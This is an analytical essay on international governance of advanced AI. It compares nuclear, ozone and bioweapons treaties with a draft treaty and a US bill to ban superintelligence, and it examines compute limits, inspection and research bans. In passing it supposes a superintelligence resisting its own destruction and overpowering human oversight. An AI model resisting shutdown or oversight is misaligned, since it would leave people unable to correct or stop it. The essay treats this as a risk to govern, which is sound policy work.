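The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets most of its members use nuclear energy but not build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though alliances and the cost of a bomb also helped keep the number down. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year. Its inspectors aim to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. Cheating is detectable because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare, take large plants to produce and leave traces that inspectors can collect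 with a cotton swab.

Inspectors can still miss a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq ran one beside the sites they visited, and they learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. They detected North Korea's violation sooner, when samples showed in 1992 that it had made more plutonium than it declared. But early detection did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

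Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes rare equipment and a great deal of power in one place, so proposals to verify limits on computing concentrate on chips. But unlike plutonium, stolen model weights can be copied in hours. A month's warning of a violation is also worth much less than in the nuclear case if AI can improve substantially in that time.

The Montreal Protocol has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Scientists can detect violations by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Discovering the problem took about six years but required no factory inspections. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of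 the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Compliance also cost little, because manufacturers had substitutes and rich countries helped poor ones pay for them.

AI has neither advantage. Satellites can see the data centre and its cooling equipment, but a training run releases nothing that a neighbouring country can measure and trace to a dangerous model. There is also no safe substitute that does everything superintelligence might do. Trade restrictions could still work for AI as they do in the Protocol, and LaForge and Orr's plan relies on similar pressure.

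The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows what happens when countries can cheat without being detected or punished. It has almost 190 members but no inspectors, and a permanent staff of about four. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. Cheating is hard to detect because a fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it thought they would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

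AI research has the same problem. An engineer who is making a model better at writing software may also be making it better at designing its successor, and an inspector could not easily tell the two apart. How closely AI resembles the nuclear case depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. If developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, the large sites that inspectors could watch will matter less, and the problem will look more like the biological one.

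### Diplomacy against the five tests

International coordination gives governments little warning of danger from AI. The United States and China have a channel for reporting incidents but have not agreed on what counts as one. Neither government can report what its companies have failed to notice. Shared testing would help, since a country that knows how a dangerous model behaves is more likely to recognise one.

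No measure the two governments have announced would let either stop a project in the other's territory. Sabotage might stop one, but it would risk war. Middle-sized countries could block a model's sale and use within their borders, but they could not prevent the developer from running it in its own data centre abroad.

The main reason to pursue diplomacy despite these weaknesses is that a binding agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the leading developers than any national law, since nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Each government already has power over its own companies and could carry out the agreement without waiting for an international agency.

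Presidents can agree on a principle in an afternoon, but working out the details takes much longer. The summits in Beijing and Shenzhen were six months apart and produced a dialogue, a channel and an unwritten understanding. The length of tasks AI systems can complete may have doubled twice in those six months.

An unwritten understanding also does little to restrain the leaders who make it. Voters cannot read it, courts cannot interpret it, and the next president may not know exactly what it was. A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which would take longer but would require someone to explain in public what the country had promised. China has no comparable check, so Americans would have to rely on inspectors to find out whether it was complying.

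## A treaty or moratorium that forbids superintelligence

Some people want governments to go beyond incident channels and shared tests and forbid superintelligence. A ban would be an exceptional tool and would need much better verification than any promise Trump and Xi have made so far.

### Pauses, prohibitions and bans

Proposals to stop AI development differ most in how the restriction ends. A timed pause ends on a set date. A conditional prohibition ends when whoever is in charge decides that certain conditions hold. A permanent ban ends only if lawmakers repeal it.

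In March 2023 more than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A fixed date is easy to check, but the six months would have ended even if no one had made the technology safer.

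The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in Persuasion that the supporters included Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The conditions are sensible but vague. If 80% of experts thought superintelligence was safe and 20% expected it to kill everyone, governments might disagree about whether that was a consensus.

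Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that did so. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, but this might be impossible if the system resisted.

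The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a summary that includes any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some of today's models might meet that definition. A law with 20-year sentences needs a clearer definition, especially since developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it.

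Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar and Sanders wanted their bill to be a top priority for Democrats if they won both houses of Congress in November. Democrats won both, but Trump could still veto the bill. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled it, he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He may have meant AI in general, because in the same speech he said he had told his officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

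### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

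The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member council, which could admit other countries later. Each member could veto any decision. A technical body would track chips and oversee training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their treaty limits computing power instead.

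| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the training compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level at which the American state laws begin to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and too high a limit could be fatal. People could keep using existing models of any size.

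The treaty would also control chips. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a data centre that the government had declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other's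 attacks, but that promise would not bind a country outside the treaty.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once:

- researchers had a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- experts agreed on which methods worked
- there were strong controls against misuse
- a globally monitored project was ready to proceed with caution

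The treaty's articles do not include these conditions. Every amendment would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could keep the prohibition in place forever.

### One training run under the treaty

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model that drafts contracts in English and French. The run needs 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the company's 128 H100s could perform in about five days.

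1. The chips are already in a declared data centre, because there are more than 16 of them. Canada has sent the technical body their location and serial numbers, and updates this register at least every 90 days.
2. The company reports the planned run and gives the technical body supervised access to its code and training data.
3. Inspectors from the United States and China visit the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors have to agree in writing before the run can start.
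4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
5. Afterwards, it can test the finished model. The company can train the model further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

If the run needed only 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the company would not need permission. If it needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would need an exemption, which the technical body could grant for uses such as medical technology. If the company went ahead in secret, it would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to build superintelligence.

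The third step gives two foreign governments a great deal of power over a Canadian business. Under the draft, an inspector could refuse permission without giving a reason, so China could block a company that competed with a Chinese one. The company could ask Canada to complain to the council, but China could veto the council's decision.

### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could use sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that spies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

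The next step is to check what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors allow only slow connections between chips, the owner can serve customers but cannot easily train anything large. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Devices built into the chips could eventually do much of this remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take another two to five years to develop.

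Anthropic argued in June 2026 that having the option of a pause would be good, but that training is easier to hide than missiles. Other countries can watch a missile test from a distance. They can also see a data centre from space, as Miotti emphasizes, but it looks much the same whether its chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

Inspectors' ability to rule out a secret training run depends heavily on its size. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was secretly training an enormous model, but much less confident that everyone was obeying the treaty's limit.

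People are the other source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview them, and treaty members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If officials suspected a secret site, they could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. The draft should copy that rule, because the United States and China are the two countries most capable of cheating.

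### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. The table shows how this requirement would fall, at that rate and at twice that rate, for a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty begins.

| Years later | FLOP needed (threefold a year) | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed (sixfold a year) | Time on 16 H100s |
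|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |

If the compute needed to train this model fell threefold a year, the run would drop below 10²² FLOP after little more than four years, and anyone could then train the model without permission. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. People could also train much more capable models without crossing the upper limit.

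The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but they would soon cover ordinary people's computers. If progress continued at threefold a year, the number of H100s that someone could own without monitoring would have to fall from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

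### The ban on research

This is why the draft also restricts research. Members would have to prevent work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered computers, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The technical body would decide which restricted research to allow under supervision and which to ban entirely.

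Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Treaty members would have to ban teaching or publishing prohibited work, so the restrictions would limit what people may say as well as what they may build. Suppose a student finds a way to halve the cost of training a model that reads X-rays, and the method works equally well for chatbots. She might have to report it to a government agency and keep it secret. Officials could monitor where she works for years afterwards. Many researchers would avoid the area because they could not be sure which work was prohibited.

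Such secrecy has a precedent in American law, which has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, since Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000.

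The research ban would also be harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in August 2025. They did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. METR's more recent finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration makes that assumption much riskier. If thousands of copies of an existing model can search for better training methods, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do. Many capable models are also already on private computers, where nobody can recall them.

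### Whether a ban is the right remedy

Someone can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still reject a ban. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, split the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book into four claims: developers can reach superintelligence with current methods, its goals will not be compatible with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first failure will be final. To justify adopting a treaty that bans superintelligence, two more claims are needed: that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues for these two far less fully. They say so only in passing, in a simplified outline of the book, but the gap they identify is real.

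Scher and colleagues partly fill this gap by arguing that governments should act early, because nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous model and because chips become harder to track as they spread. Barrett and colleagues counter that a country could sign later, or sign now and withdraw. But if waiting is a mistake, a country can correct it only before the catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the book's argument leaves out other ways of training AI that might be safer. The draft could even hinder these, since a safer general method might also be more efficient.

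Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and he objects to people who treat those odds as fixed. So he wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. Miotti thinks nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, and cites Amodei's own estimate that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models. Amodei's plan gives the world the benefits of AI sooner if careful engineering can raise that percentage fast enough, but otherwise it only delays the disaster.

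### Whether governments would agree

The most common objection is that the United States and China will never sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries have already announced a channel for incidents. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined. This suggests some developers are racing mainly because they expect others to race, and a treaty could change that expectation.

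Miotti replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But this proves little, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty only came into force in 1970, after 25 years in which nobody had used one. His stronger argument is that a few governments could enforce an agreement because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, though this does not show that they will want to.

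Another objection is that a halt would help authoritarian states. This is a good argument against a ban in only one country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Sanders–Casar bill has this weakness, because it would bind Americans at once and seek agreements with other countries later. Congress could delay the ban until China adopted a similar one, but China would then decide when the ban started.

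The objection is weaker against a treaty that also binds China. The United States would give up its technological lead, but China would give up the chance to overtake it. The treaty would still favour whichever country was better at cheating. An authoritarian government may be better at this, because it can punish whistleblowers and has no free press to expose a secret project.

### What people would lose

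Amodei also objects that a halt would delay great benefits, especially in medicine. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and build new ones for particular purposes. But such systems might not achieve everything a superintelligence could.

About 60 million people die each year. For a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, so that during a ten-year ban 200 million people would die whom it would have saved. Suppose also that without a ban there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people alive, an expected loss of 800 million lives. If the ban eliminated that risk, it would save four times as many lives as were lost through the delay. If it only reduced the risk to 8%, it would save an expected 160 million lives, fewer than the 200 million lost. The case for a long ban therefore depends on how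 much researchers would reduce the risk during it. People who also count the lives of future generations would accept a much longer ban for a smaller reduction in risk.

Governments might also abuse their powers to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up in control of an obedient superintelligence. That is a fair reply to people who would do nothing, but a weaker one to people who prefer licensing, which could reduce the same danger without policing research. Inspectors would also see valuable code and data, and although the draft would bar them from removing data from the site, they could remember what they had read.

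### When the ban ends

A ban could make the eventual race to superintelligence worse if chips and ideas accumulate while it lasts. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by 20% a year, it would be about six times as large after ten years, and companies could start much bigger training runs as soon as the ban ended. A pause with a fixed end date is especially risky because everyone can prepare for that date.

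Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the council cap chip production. The research ban would also leave fewer new methods waiting to be used, and a single monitored project would replace the race. This could work if both countries agreed to end the ban together, but probably not if one of them withdrew. If the United States gave notice, China would have 12 months to prepare for a race, and it could not easily force the Americans to disable their chips.

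### The treaty and the bill against the five tests

As of December 2026, no government has adopted the draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill is not law, so neither currently gives notice of anything or stops anything. It is fairer to compare real laws, which companies can evade, with how the treaty and the bill would probably work if governments adopted them than with a treaty that everyone obeys.

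The treaty would give ample warning of large training runs, because developers would have to declare them in advance. It would be much worse at detecting a small team using a more efficient method. The bill's new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, but only where American officials had access.

Both would let officials stop a new model before anyone trained it, which none of the state laws does. The treaty would do less about existing models. Limiting new training would not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, because today's models can already carry one out. If the United States or China openly broke the treaty, the other could stop it only by risking war.

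If both the United States and China signed, the treaty could apply almost worldwide, because they could deny chips to almost everyone else. Without China, it would reach no further than an American law. The bill would cover most of the leading developers, but not the Chinese ones.

Once the treaty was in force, the head of the technical body could tighten its limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree to keep the change. Adopting the treaty would be slow, however. If negotiations took five years and efficiency improved threefold a year, the limits in the first draft would be 243 times too high by the time countries signed it.

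The treaty does worst on the test of restraint. The council would review any attack on a data centre, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves, and neither voters nor an independent court could overrule a veto. The bill would do better, because American courts could hear appeals against the department's decisions and a later Congress could repeal the law, including its permanent ban.
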